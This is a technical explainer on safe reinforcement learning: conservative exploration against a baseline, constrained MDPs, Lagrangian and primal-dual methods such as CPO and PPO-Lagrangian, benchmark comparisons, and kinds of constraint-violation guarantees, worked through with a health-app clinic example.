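The definition can work in simpler settings. Wu and colleagues guaranteed it for one-step problems in which the baseline's reward is fixed and known and no reward is negative, because the learner can then tell directly how much reward it can risk. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang also study conditions on received rewards in several one-step problems.

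Taking expectations on both sides of the condition removes the effect of luck by averaging over every course the learning process could have taken, including the lasting effects of its actions. This describes the goal well, but the learner cannot check whether the condition holds because it sees only one course. To check it, the learner would have to build a model of the environment and replay its learning in the model many times, and the error in that calculation grows with time.

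The definition that Garcelon and colleagues adopted takes the sequence of policies actually used as given, and averages only over what could have happened under those policies:

E[R₁ + … + R_t | policies used] ≥ (1 − α)·E[R₁ + … + R_t | baseline throughout], for every t.

The learner has a record of which policies it used and can estimate their expected rewards from its data. If the process starts over with each patient, this becomes the condition at the beginning of this section.

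### CUCRL2, a learner for systems without resets

CUCRL2 enforces this condition on a system that runs continuously. It extends an optimistic algorithm called UCRL2 and works in phases of varying length. Each phase goes as follows:

1. From its counts, the algorithm estimates the reward and the next-state probabilities for each action in each state, with confidence intervals. Together the intervals define a set of plausible models.
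2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any plausible model. This is the optimistic policy.
3. It calculates the lowest long-run average that the same policy could have in any plausible model.
4. It adds up these pessimistic values for all past phases and the proposed one, with a deduction for the chance that a phase began in a bad state. It compares the sum with (1 − α) times the most the baseline could have earned.
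5. If the sum is high enough, it runs the optimistic policy. If not, it runs the baseline.
6. It ends the phase once it has doubled its observations of some action in some state, or once the phase is one step longer than the last.

The length limit is needed because the fourth step has to allow for how long an untested policy might run. Data from baseline phases also go into the counts, so the learner keeps learning while it runs the baseline.

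The regret of CUCRL2 grows with the square root of time, as it does for UCRL2. However, the proven limit on the time spent on the baseline grows at the same rate, while in one-step problems it grows only logarithmically. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it doesn't cover permanent damage, which operators are likely to fear most. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could do without this assumption.

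They tested CUCRL2 on two simulated problems. In the first, a manager decides each month how much stock to order. CUCRL2 met the condition throughout at every α they tried, while UCRL2 often broke it in the first 15,000 steps. The second was a maintenance problem with 121 states, in which the baseline replaced worn components at a fixed threshold but acted at random 30% of the time. With α = 0.001, UCRL2 broke the condition 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never broke it but learned more slowly.

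### A guarantee for every patient

A condition on the running total becomes weaker as the learner succeeds. Suppose the app has found the best policy and used it for 1,000 patients, earning 36 points per patient when the condition requires 27. With the surplus of 9,000 points, it could give the next 333 patients a policy that earns no points and still satisfy the condition.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* replaces the running total with a separate requirement for each episode. The policy for every patient must have a value of at least γ, which is the baseline's value minus a tolerated loss κ. With a baseline of 30 and γ = 27, κ is again 3. The learner can no longer save up a surplus from some patients to offset a shortfall for others, so it has to explore within each patient's course of treatment. The StepMix algorithm does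 this by blending two policies.

StepMix first computes an optimistic policy, much as UCBVI does. It then considers a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first h days and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h running from 0 to 60. For each candidate it calculates a lower confidence bound on the value, and it picks the smallest h for which that bound is at least γ. Suppose the bound is 28 when the app follows the baseline for 50 days, but 26 when it does so for 49. StepMix mixes the two candidates in proportions that bring the bound to exactly 27:

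ρ = (28 − 27) / (28 − 26) = 0.5.

The patient gets the clinic's schedule for 49 days. On day 50 the app chooses at random between the schedule's message and the optimistic one, and from day 51 it follows the optimistic policy. As the estimates improve, the switch can come earlier, until the app uses the optimistic policy from the first day. If data are still so scarce that even the baseline's lower bound is below γ, the app uses the baseline.

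Experimenting late in the course leaves less time for a bad choice to lower the total. But the total doesn't include harm that appears after day 60, such as the patient deleting the app on day 61 because of a late message.

With high probability StepMix meets the requirement for all patients, and up to logarithmic factors its regret is at most of the order of

√(S·A·H³·K) + S²·A·H³ + S·A·H³·Δ·(1/κ² + S/κ).

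The leading term is the same as for a learner without the requirement, and the added terms don't grow with K. The lower bound of Yang and colleagues also applies here, since any learner that meets the requirement for every patient also meets it in total. The StepMix paper calls the result near-optimal on this basis. That is fair for very large K, but with the app's numbers, the part of the guarantee that contains Δ is about 180 times the corresponding term in the lower bound, ignoring constants. The leading term would exceed the added terms only after about 80 billion patients.

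A variant called EpsMix makes one random choice at the start of each course of treatment. If the lower bound on expected outcome is 20 for the optimistic policy and 30 for the baseline, EpsMix gives the whole optimistic policy to 30% of patients and the baseline to the others, for an average of 27. This makes every patient's expected outcome acceptable before the draw, but those assigned the optimistic policy then have a lower bound of only 20, and a clinic might reasonably object. StepMix doesn't randomize between whole treatments, but its guarantee also covers only expected value, so an individual patient can do badly under either algorithm.

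In simulations with five states, five actions and episodes of three steps, both algorithms found the best policy without breaking the requirement, while a standard optimistic learner broke it early. These problems are far smaller than the app, and the baselines were calculated from the true values of the best policy. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and Xu, 2021) also limits the loss in each episode, but compares the learner with a conservative policy re-estimated from all the data so far.

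### Checks at intervals

A clinic that reviews its figures only once a month may not need the condition to hold every day. In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues studied a condition that applies only at fixed checkpoints, so the learner can explore before it has built up a surplus and make up any shortfall by the next checkpoint. With α = 0.1 and a review every ten days, the app can try a new action on the first day and then meet the condition by following the baseline for nine days. Before each action, the algorithm checks whether returning to the baseline until the next review would be enough to meet the condition.

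As the interval between reviews gets longer, the guaranteed extra regret shrinks and can reach zero. But the reviews must be predictable. If one can come on any day, the learner has to meet the original condition every day. The learner can also make up a shortfall only if the baseline restores the budget at its usual rate, an assumption that lasting effects undermine. An app that has lost a patient's attention may not be able to make up the shortfall before the next review.

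Garcelon and colleagues tested this on recorded ratings of 40 jokes, where the algorithm learned the taste of one new user at a time. Without checkpoints, their improved algorithm had less than half the regret of an earlier conservative method. As the checkpoints were spaced further apart, its performance approached that of a learner without the condition.

### Larger problems

CUCRL2 and StepMix count how often each action has occurred in each state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous measurements. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates a policy's value directly from past episodes, giving more weight to those the policy would have been likely to produce. This is a form of off-policy evaluation. The algorithm runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate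 if the pessimistic estimates for all policies so far satisfy the condition, and the baseline otherwise. As with earlier algorithms, the condition doesn't change the leading term of the regret guarantee. The guarantee requires the policies to be similar enough for data from some to be informative about the others.

The theoretical confidence intervals were too wide to be useful. In a simulated task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the algorithm needed more than 5,000 rounds to reach the best policy, so Daoudi and colleagues capped the intervals by hand. The capped version never broke the condition, but α was a lenient 0.5, and the proof no longer applied once the intervals were capped.

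For neural networks, they gave up the guarantee and instead trained several networks to estimate each policy's value, treating disagreement among the estimates as uncertainty. On two simulated walking and running robots, the learner met the condition most of the time. It needed a stricter internal limit to meet it consistently, because such networks tend to overestimate values.

The condition made learning faster on these robots, perhaps because the baseline produced useful data. The baseline was a policy from halfway through an earlier training run, so it already moved the robots reasonably well. An existing system may produce less useful data, as the old thermostat control in the Indiana house did.

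The condition can also protect against a poorly designed learner. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, tested an earlier form of the same algorithm on the stock-ordering problem, using a class of policies that could not represent a good ordering rule. Without the condition, the learner did worse than the baseline for the entire run, but with it, performance stayed close to the baseline. An operator who doubts the engineers' choice of algorithm might value this protection more than a regret bound. But all the experiments in this section ran in simulation or on recorded ratings, so they did not test whether such a guarantee would persuade an operator.

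### How much the baseline can guarantee

Most of these algorithms assume that the baseline's value is known from past records. If it isn't, the learner can estimate it while running and compare its own performance with the upper end of the confidence interval. For one-step problems, this barely changes the regret bound of Wu and colleagues, in which one constant rises from 6 to 7. Garcelon and colleagues describe the equivalent for CUCRL2 as very pessimistic, since the learner has to assume that the baseline did badly whenever it ran and would have done well otherwise.

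StepMix requires the baseline policy but not its value. It can also learn a baseline from records of an unknown safe policy, but the theorem requires about H⁵·S·A/κ̄² episodes, where κ̄ is half the distance between that policy's value and γ. For the app, that is around 35 billion courses of treatment.

Old records can also make the requirement inaccurate. If the clinic measured its schedule in summer and patients walk less in winter, the requirement will be too high, and the app will count some policies as losses even though they beat the schedule. If the schedule has become more effective since it was measured, the requirement will be too low.

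A more serious weakness is that the condition can hold on average while one group loses heavily. Suppose 80% of patients work in offices and 20% work night shifts, and the schedule is worth 30 points to both. A new policy is worth 33 to office workers but only 12 to shift workers, because it wakes them up. The average is 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 12 = 28.8, which is above 27, so the app could use this policy indefinitely. Requiring the condition to hold in every episode doesn't help if the calculation treats a patient's group as random. The clinic could set a separate condition for each group, but shift workers would then have to build up their own budget, which would take much longer with only a fifth of the patients.

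Finally, the baseline may itself be harmful. With α = 0.1, nine patients on the schedule allow the app to explore with one, whether the schedule is excellent or nearly useless, so a bad schedule stays in use until the app has explored enough to replace it. A clinic that uses StepMix can choose γ on medical grounds, but γ must be below what the schedule already achieves, because otherwise the algorithm has no safe policy to start from. If the schedule raises step counts by sending people with blisters out for a walk, every algorithm in this section will count that as a success, because the reward includes only steps.

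## Limits on expected cost

A clinic that worries about blisters can count them separately from steps. It assigns a *cost* to each harmful event, or to each use of something scarce, and sets a limit b on the total that patients may incur on average. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, state the version for courses of fixed length, which in the notation used so far reads:

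maximise E[R₁ + … + R_H] subject to E[C₁ + … + C_H] ≤ b.

C₁ to C_H are the daily costs, and both expectations are averages over everyone a policy might treat. If every prompt costs 1 and b = 20, the app may send 30 prompts to one patient as long as others get few enough to keep the average at or below 20. A policy's *safety margin* is how far its expected cost falls below the limit. The *Slater margin* is the largest safety margin any policy can reach, which is 20 here because the app could send no prompts.

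### Occupancy measures

UCBVI's simple day-by-day planning works when the best prompt for an inactive patient doesn't depend on what the app sends to active patients. A limit on expected cost rules out this kind of planning, because every prompt to an inactive patient uses up allowance that the app could have used for somebody else. The app has to plan for all states together instead.

The standard solution describes a policy by how often it does each thing. Let xₕ(s, a) be the probability that on day h a patient is in state s and the app takes action a. These numbers form the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected reward is the sum of xₕ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all days, states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with c(s, a). The numbers also have to be consistent, because the patients in a state on Tuesday must have come from somewhere on Monday:

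Σₐ xₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ xₕ(s, a)·P(s′ | s, a).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when action a is taken in state s. On the first day, the totals must match the mix of patients who enrol.

All these expressions are weighted sums of the unknowns, so the problem is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves efficiently. The app has 60 × 20 × 5 = 6,000 unknowns, 1,200 consistency equations and one constraint for the limit. The probability that the policy sends a message in a given state on a given day is the share of patients who are in that state and receive the message, divided by the share who are in that state. If 30% of patients are in a certain state on day 10, and 12% of all patients are in that state and receive the message about social support, the policy sends that message there with probability 0.12/0.30 = 0.4.

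The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the theory for endless, discounted problems. A policy that uses a patient's whole history can do no better than the best one that uses only the current state. But the best policy may have to choose at random, and it may depend on who enrols. If the clinic recruits more inactive patients, the best treatment for the active ones can change, because all patients share one limit.

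With a single limit, the app has an optimal policy that follows a fixed rule everywhere except perhaps in one state on one day, where it chooses between two actions at random. This is because a solvable linear programme of this kind has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, here 1,201. Each of the 1,200 combinations of day and state needs at least one non-zero unknown, for the action taken there, if any patients reach it, which leaves one for a second action.

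### Why a penalty is not a limit

Designers often avoid the constraint by multiplying the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtracting the result from the reward. Suppose the clinic has just two policies, policy A with demanding walking targets and policy B with gentle ones. The cost is the chance of an injury during the course, and its limit is 0.10. Benefit is scaled so that policy A's benefit equals 1.

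| | Benefit | Chance of injury | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A for 20%, B for 80% | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A's chance of injury is 0.3, three times the limit of 0.1, and B's is 0.05. If the app gives A to a share p of patients and B to the rest, the average chance of injury is 0.05 + 0.25p, so p can be at most 0.2. At p = 0.2, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, the highest the clinic can get within its limit.

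No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture. Below 1.6 the penalised score favours A for everyone, and above 1.6 it favours B for everyone. At exactly 1.6 every mixture scores 0.52, including those that break the limit, so maximising the score does not single out the 20% mixture. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". Unlike an ordinary decision problem, a CMDP may have no optimal policy without randomness. The exception is a limit near the lowest or highest achievable value, where one policy dominates.

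The jump also occurs in practice. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent should reach a goal without stepping in lava. Subtracting a lava penalty from the reward cut visits to the lava almost to the minimum even at the smallest weight tried, 0.01, so larger weights could reduce them only slightly further.

A penalty can enforce a limit if the state includes the cost so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough penalty on courses whose total cost exceeds the limit keeps the expected cost within it. This works for prompts because the app can count them as it sends them. It doesn't help with A and B, because a single injury exceeds the limit of 0.10. The penalty therefore applies to every injury, and any weight large enough to enforce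 the limit makes B the optimal choice.

### The Lagrangian method

The weight becomes more useful if it can change during training. Subtract λ times the *excess* cost, the amount above the limit:

L(p, λ) = 0.6 + 0.4p − λ·(0.25p − 0.05).

This expression is the *Lagrangian*. It can be treated as a game in which one player chooses p to make it large and an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to make it small. If p exceeds 0.2, the opponent can make the expression as low as they like by raising λ. If p is 0.2 or less, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the benefit, 0.6 + 0.4p. The benefit grows with p, so the first player's best choice is p = 0.2.

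If the opponent moves first and chooses λ, the best reply earns the larger of 1 − 0.2λ (with A) and 0.6 + 0.05λ (with B). The opponent minimizes this by choosing λ = 1.6, where the two lines cross and the value is again 0.68. This λ is also the rate at which the value rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the clinic give A to another 4% of patients and gain 0.016, which is 1.6 times the increase in the limit.

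The Slater margin limits how large the optimal λ can be. B has a margin of 0.05 and earns 0.08 less than the best mixture, so the optimal λ is at most 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, which is its exact value here. When even the safest policy barely meets the limit, the optimal λ can be very large. If the clinic set the limit at 0.04, no policy could meet it and λ would rise without bound.

In practice nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

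λ ← max{ 0, λ + η·(measured cost − limit) }.

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Methods like this are *primal-dual*, because they update the policy (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable) in turn. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 1, and the learner picks whichever policy scores higher, with ties going to A. It picks A for eight rounds, and each raises λ by 0.20, to 1.6. The policies then tie, so it picks A again and λ rises to 1.8. It picks B for the next four rounds, and each lowers λ by 0.05, back to 1.6. The cycle of one A and four Bs then repeats.

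Over each cycle, the average chance of injury is exactly 0.10 and the average benefit is exactly 0.68, although neither policy achieves this alone. A clinic that stopped training after a round with A and deployed that policy would injure three times as many patients as it allows. The average excess is limited because λ accumulates the excess from each round. If λ starts at 0, the total excess over K rounds can't exceed λ/η, so with λ at most 1.8, the average excess after 100 rounds is at most 0.018, but this guarantee doesn't apply to the last policy.

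One remedy is to use an average of the policies from many rounds of updates. Liu, Li and Yang build each policy as such a mixture, which for the clinic would mean drawing one of the saved policies at random for each patient. If the policies are neural networks, this requires storing many copies, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. *ReLOAD* and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) instead develop updates whose last policy converges to a solution.

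Neural networks usually change gradually and already choose actions with some randomness, so they can settle between A and B, but they still tend to overshoot. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, point out that λ falls once a policy is within the limit, which lets the reward dominate and can push the policy out again. They also suggest that the network that estimates rewards may contribute, because it has trained mostly on unsafe or borderline behaviour and its estimates may be poor once the policy becomes safe.

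Whether the policy converges can also depend on the relative speed of the updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. The post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, where the limit requires choosing the first action at least half the time. When the multiplier updated faster, the policy converged to choosing the first action half the time. When the policy updated faster, it kept swinging between extremes. Yet almost all the constrained-learning papers with two speeds updated the policy faster, according to the post. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) is one example.

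### Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which deals with the limit afresh at every update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. From recent episodes, CPO estimates how a small change Δ in the network's parameters would affect reward (g) and cost (q). With C as the current expected cost, it then solves

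maximise g·Δ subject to C + q·Δ ≤ b and D(Δ) ≤ δ.

D measures how much the action probabilities change, and δ keeps the step small enough to keep the estimates roughly accurate. If no small step can bring the cost within the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost. The policy can still exceed the limit because g and q are estimated from samples and the straight-line approximation is not exact.

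PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested at OpenAI in 2019, is simpler. It builds on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a popular method that makes actions more likely if they did better than expected and limits how far each update can go. The "better than expected" part is an action's *advantage*. PPO-Lagrangian computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, and trains on

(reward advantage − λ·cost advantage) / (1 + λ).

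Dividing by 1 + λ, which some versions leave out, keeps a large λ from causing huge steps. Suppose a demanding prompt has a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.3. Raising λ from 1 to 2 changes the combined advantage from 0.05 to about −0.07, so the update makes the prompt less likely instead of more likely.

A 2020 refinement adjusts the penalty weight with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool. The basic rule responds only to the excess cost accumulated so far. PID also responds to the current excess and its trend, so the weight can start falling before the cost drops below the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that this is meant to reduce oscillation and overshoot but leaves more settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) found only a narrow range of settings that kept training fairly stable on a task with several limits.

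### Benchmark results

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, and each method normally had ten runs from different random starts. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Settings where it was safe | Settings where it had the highest safe reward (of 24) |
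|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Price that adjusts | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Price with PID control | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining allowance to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that rises after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Constrains each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |

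PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but rarely earned the highest reward. Ordinary tuning may explain this more than the way it handles cost. On a block-pushing task, limiting PPO to smaller updates raised the reward of three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

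PPO-Lagrangian looks much worse on HASARD, a 2025 benchmark of tasks in a first-person video game. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists its archived results, in which the average cost met the limit in only 3 of 18 settings. But in 14 of the other 15, the average cost exceeded the limit by less than 15%. The method pushes the average cost toward the limit itself, so a pass-or-fail score depends on small deviations to either side.

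The fixed penalty met the limit in 11 of the 18 settings, but its cost was usually far from the limit, much as the A/B example would suggest. In one setting its cost was 24 against a limit of 5. In another its cost was 0.03, but its reward was only 0.01, compared with 62 for plain PPO. The archived results rest on three training runs per method. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extends about 40% either side of the average score with three runs, and 22% with five.

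Liu, Zhang and Cong tested CPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark, and its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on six of them. They caution that CPO may need more training than the one to three million steps they allowed. On a simulated two-legged runner, a Lagrangian version of the SAC algorithm had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389, so some episodes had costs far above the average. Even a policy that meets the limit on average can exceed it in many episodes. On a navigation task, another Lagrangian method averaged 24.1 with a standard deviation of 22.

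Yu and colleagues also measured how often policies exceeded the limit during training. On a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit on average but had exceeded it in 38.7% of training updates. Their method reduced this to 6.7%, with almost the same final reward. It recalculates the penalty weight from each batch of episodes and can start penalising before the average cost reaches the limit. The weight moved more than eleven times as far per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, which fits the earlier argument that it should change faster than the policy. Speed alone is not enough, because a simpler variant with a similar amount of weight movement and a fixed early penalty still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

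Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged. If such an algorithm were trained on patients, violations during training would harm them.

### One patient in five

Under the best permitted mixture, one patient in five receives treatment A, which has a 30% chance of causing injury. As with EpsMix, each patient's risk is an acceptable 10% before assignment, but afterwards the clinic knows who faces 30%. Clinical trials also assign patients at random, usually on the grounds that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, but this clinic already knows that A is six times as likely as B to injure a patient.

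Randomising within each patient's course addresses part of the objection. The division described earlier converts the mixture's occupancy measure into a single policy with the same average benefit and injury rate. All patients then start under the same plan, and nobody is assigned to A for the full 60 days. As with the baseline condition, protecting each group requires a separate limit. Each limit adds one constraint to the linear programme and may add one more random choice. Limits on the probability of harm, or on every state, are separate requirements.

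The clinic could also give everyone B instead of randomising. This would lose 0.08, or 12% of the achievable benefit, which many doctors would consider a small loss in return for a treatment they can explain. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that in many applications randomness is "just too hard to sell", because nobody can say why a particular customer got a particular result. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible but doesn't justify it.

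According to the same post, banning randomness can, in the worst case, worsen performance by the entire difference between the best and the worst policy. Even checking whether any fixed rule satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. For the app, the loss would probably be small, since a single limit requires a random choice in at most one of 1,200 combinations of day and state.

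Some patients might prefer A because it also brings more benefit. If patients could choose their treatment instead of being assigned one by lottery, those who received A would have consented to it. But if more than a fifth chose A, the average would exceed the limit, and the clinic would have to decide whether the limit should apply to risks that patients knowingly accept.

### Setting the limit and measuring the cost

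The mathematics does not determine the limit b. Benchmark designers often choose limits that make a test informative, which has little to do with how much harm is acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally sets a different limit for each task. When it used a limit of 20 for all six tasks, every method's reward fell to almost nothing on two of them. In a clinic, the choice belongs to doctors, patients and regulators. They can discuss "ten injuries per hundred patients" more easily than a penalty weight of 1.6, though the penalty weight that training arrives at indicates how much a stricter limit would reduce the reward.

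A limit on expected cost applies to measured cost, so the true cost can exceed it when harms are underreported. If patients report only half of their injuries, A appears to have a cost of 0.15 and B a cost of 0.025. The algorithm will then give A to 60% of patients, because 0.025 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.10. The true injury rate is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.20, twice the limit, even though the recorded rate meets it. Underreporting also affects a fixed penalty. With λ = 2, the algorithm selects B for everyone if patients report every injury, but A for everyone if they report only half.

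If the clinic phones a random sample of patients and discovers the shortfall, it can halve the limit on reported injuries to 0.05, which restores the 20% mixture. One correction for all patients won't work if reporting differs between policies. For example, if people injured under A tend to delete the app, the clinic might record only a third of A's injuries but all of B's. A would then appear to meet the limit exactly, and everyone would receive A. The clinic therefore has to check each policy's patients separately, including those who have stopped using the app.

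Some harms have no obvious measure that can be counted, so designers try to infer the cost from human judgements or examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost with three methods that learn the cost from preferences. The limit on the true cost was 20 for all six tasks. One of the three methods exceeded it on every task, with a cost of up to 28. Another stayed below it on every task, but achieved a reward of 5.8 on a navigation task, compared with 23.5 when training used the true cost. The third came close to the results with the true cost on most tasks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) infers safe behaviour from expert examples. On one simulated task, its method cut the true cost by 76%, compared with 27% and 17% for two earlier methods.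 These comparisons are possible because a simulator records the true cost, whereas a clinic would have to examine patients to establish it.

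## Keeping within cost limits while still learning

A clinic that has set a limit on injuries and can count them still has to decide which patients the limit protects. It may cover only people treated after learning has finished, or also those whose treatment the algorithm learns from. Write Jₖ for the expected total cost of the policy that patient k receives, b for the limit and ε for a small error. Researchers prove at least four different promises:

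| Promise | Condition | In the clinic, with a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy nearly obeys (*relaxed feasibility*) | Its expected cost is at most b + ε | With ε = 0.01, the delivered policy injures at most 11% of patients |
| The final policy obeys exactly (*strict feasibility*) | Its expected cost is at most b | The delivered policy injures at most 10% |
| Total violation grows slowly | The sum of max{0, Jₖ − b} grows more slowly than K | The average excess risk per patient shrinks as more people enrol |
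| Every episode obeys | Jₖ ≤ b for every k | Nobody, from the first patient on, starts under a policy with a risk above 10% |

The names of these guarantees don't reliably show how they differ. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that researchers use "hard constraints" both when total violation grows slowly and when the constraints are met in every episode. All four guarantees hold only with high probability and apply to expected cost, so even the last allows individual injuries.

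### How safe patients hide unsafe ones

Lagrangian methods, which put an adjustable weight λ on cost, usually have guarantees about the signed sum of Jₖ − b, in which policies below the limit offset policies above it. In the earlier example, treatment A injures 30% of patients and treatment B 5%, and the learner settled into a cycle of one A and four Bs. Each cycle adds 0.20 − 4 × 0.05 = 0 to the signed sum. Over 1,000 patients the sum doesn't change, although 200 people received a treatment with three times the permitted risk. The positive parts alone add up to 200 × 0.20 = 40, and they grow by another 40 with every further thousand patients.

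*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens in practice. In its experiment, a standard primal-dual learner trained on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The learner's average violation shrank, but its individual policies kept swinging across the cost limit. A different learning rate changed the speed of the swings but not their size.

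A clinic that cares only about the total number of injuries could reasonably use the signed sum. The thousand patients above suffer 200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05 = 100 injuries on average, the same number as if each had faced a 10% risk. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues correctly make the usual objection that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash, and the signed sum is inadequate if the clinic has promised each patient that limit. It is also risky when the violations come first, because if A goes to the first 200 patients and the trial then stops early, no later patients offset the excess.

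To damp the swings, Müller and colleagues added a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a pull on the price λ towards zero:

λ ← max{ 0, (1 − ητ)·λ + η·(measured cost − limit) }.

Here η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the pull. They also cap λ at a maximum. With these changes, they proved that the sum of the positive violations grows at most on the order of K^0.93, barely slower than K. Under that bound, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a bound of √K. The method did better in simulation, with settings chosen by experiment instead of those in the proof.

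A bound on the sum of positive violations also restricts how many patients can receive a policy that far exceeds the limit. If the violations over 1,000 patients add up to 10, at most 100 patients can have received a policy that exceeded the limit by 0.10 or more. A bound on the signed sum doesn't guarantee this, because policies under the limit can offset those over it.

### The price of exact obedience

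Liu, Li and Yang worked out how many episodes it takes to learn a final policy that nearly or exactly obeys the cost limit. In both cases, the policy's reward must also be within ε of the best possible under the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, nearly obeying the limit takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, as many as learning with no limit. Obeying it exactly takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the Slater margin, the furthest below the limit that any policy can get.

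The ratio between the two figures is H²/ζ². With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5 it is 100/0.25 = 400, constants aside.

The learner needs the extra data because, to be sure of obeying the real limit, it aims for a slightly stricter one, b − Δ. A policy that meets the stricter limit always exists, because replacing the best permitted policy with the safest one in a share Δ/ζ of episodes lowers the expected cost by at least Δ. This loses at most H·Δ/ζ of reward, so to keep the loss around ε, Δ has to be around εζ/H. The learner must then estimate costs to within εζ/H instead of ε, which with H = 10 and ζ = 0.5 means 20 times as precisely. Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes 400 times as many episodes.

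For the walking app with an ε of 6 points, learning a policy that nearly obeys the limit takes 600,000 patients, the same number as learning without a limit. But ε also applies to the number of prompts, so a policy that should send at most 20 may send 26 on average. Learning a policy that obeys the limit exactly takes (60/20)² = 9 times as many patients, or 5.4 million.

Rare harms are harder because the margin cannot exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.10 injuries per patient and a margin of 0.05, the ratio is 1.44 million. That probably overstates the difficulty, since the formula allows for a cost of up to 1 every day and injuries are far less frequent.

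Both results are close to the best possible in the worst case. The bound for meeting the limit exactly matches a known minimum for learners that can test any action in any state of a simulator, and learning from real episodes can't be easier than that. The final policy from Liu, Li and Yang is a random choice among all the policies used during learning. A patient treated years later could get one from the first week, and the limit holds only on average over the random choice. The algorithm also needs ζ as an input, so a clinic would have to know it in advance.

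Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found a similar gap for systems judged on their long-run average reward. Obeying the limit exactly again multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ², with ζ now measured per step. Their learner also chooses randomly among policies, but it draws one at the start and follows it forever. A factory with a single heating network could therefore draw a policy that stays above the limit permanently, even though the average over all possible draws obeys the limit exactly.

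### Obeying from the first patient

To stay within the cost limit in every episode, a learning algorithm must start with a policy already known to be safe. Without one, the first policy it tries might exceed the limit, because it has no data on the costs of its actions. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode and still bring its average regret to zero, even in one-step problems.

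The standard solution assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and gives the learner that cost. This differs from conservative exploration, where the baseline sets a minimum reward. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues consider the assumption mild because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. An app can always send no prompts, for example, but the operator of a heating network has to supply heat in January and would need to show that the existing rules stay below the limit.

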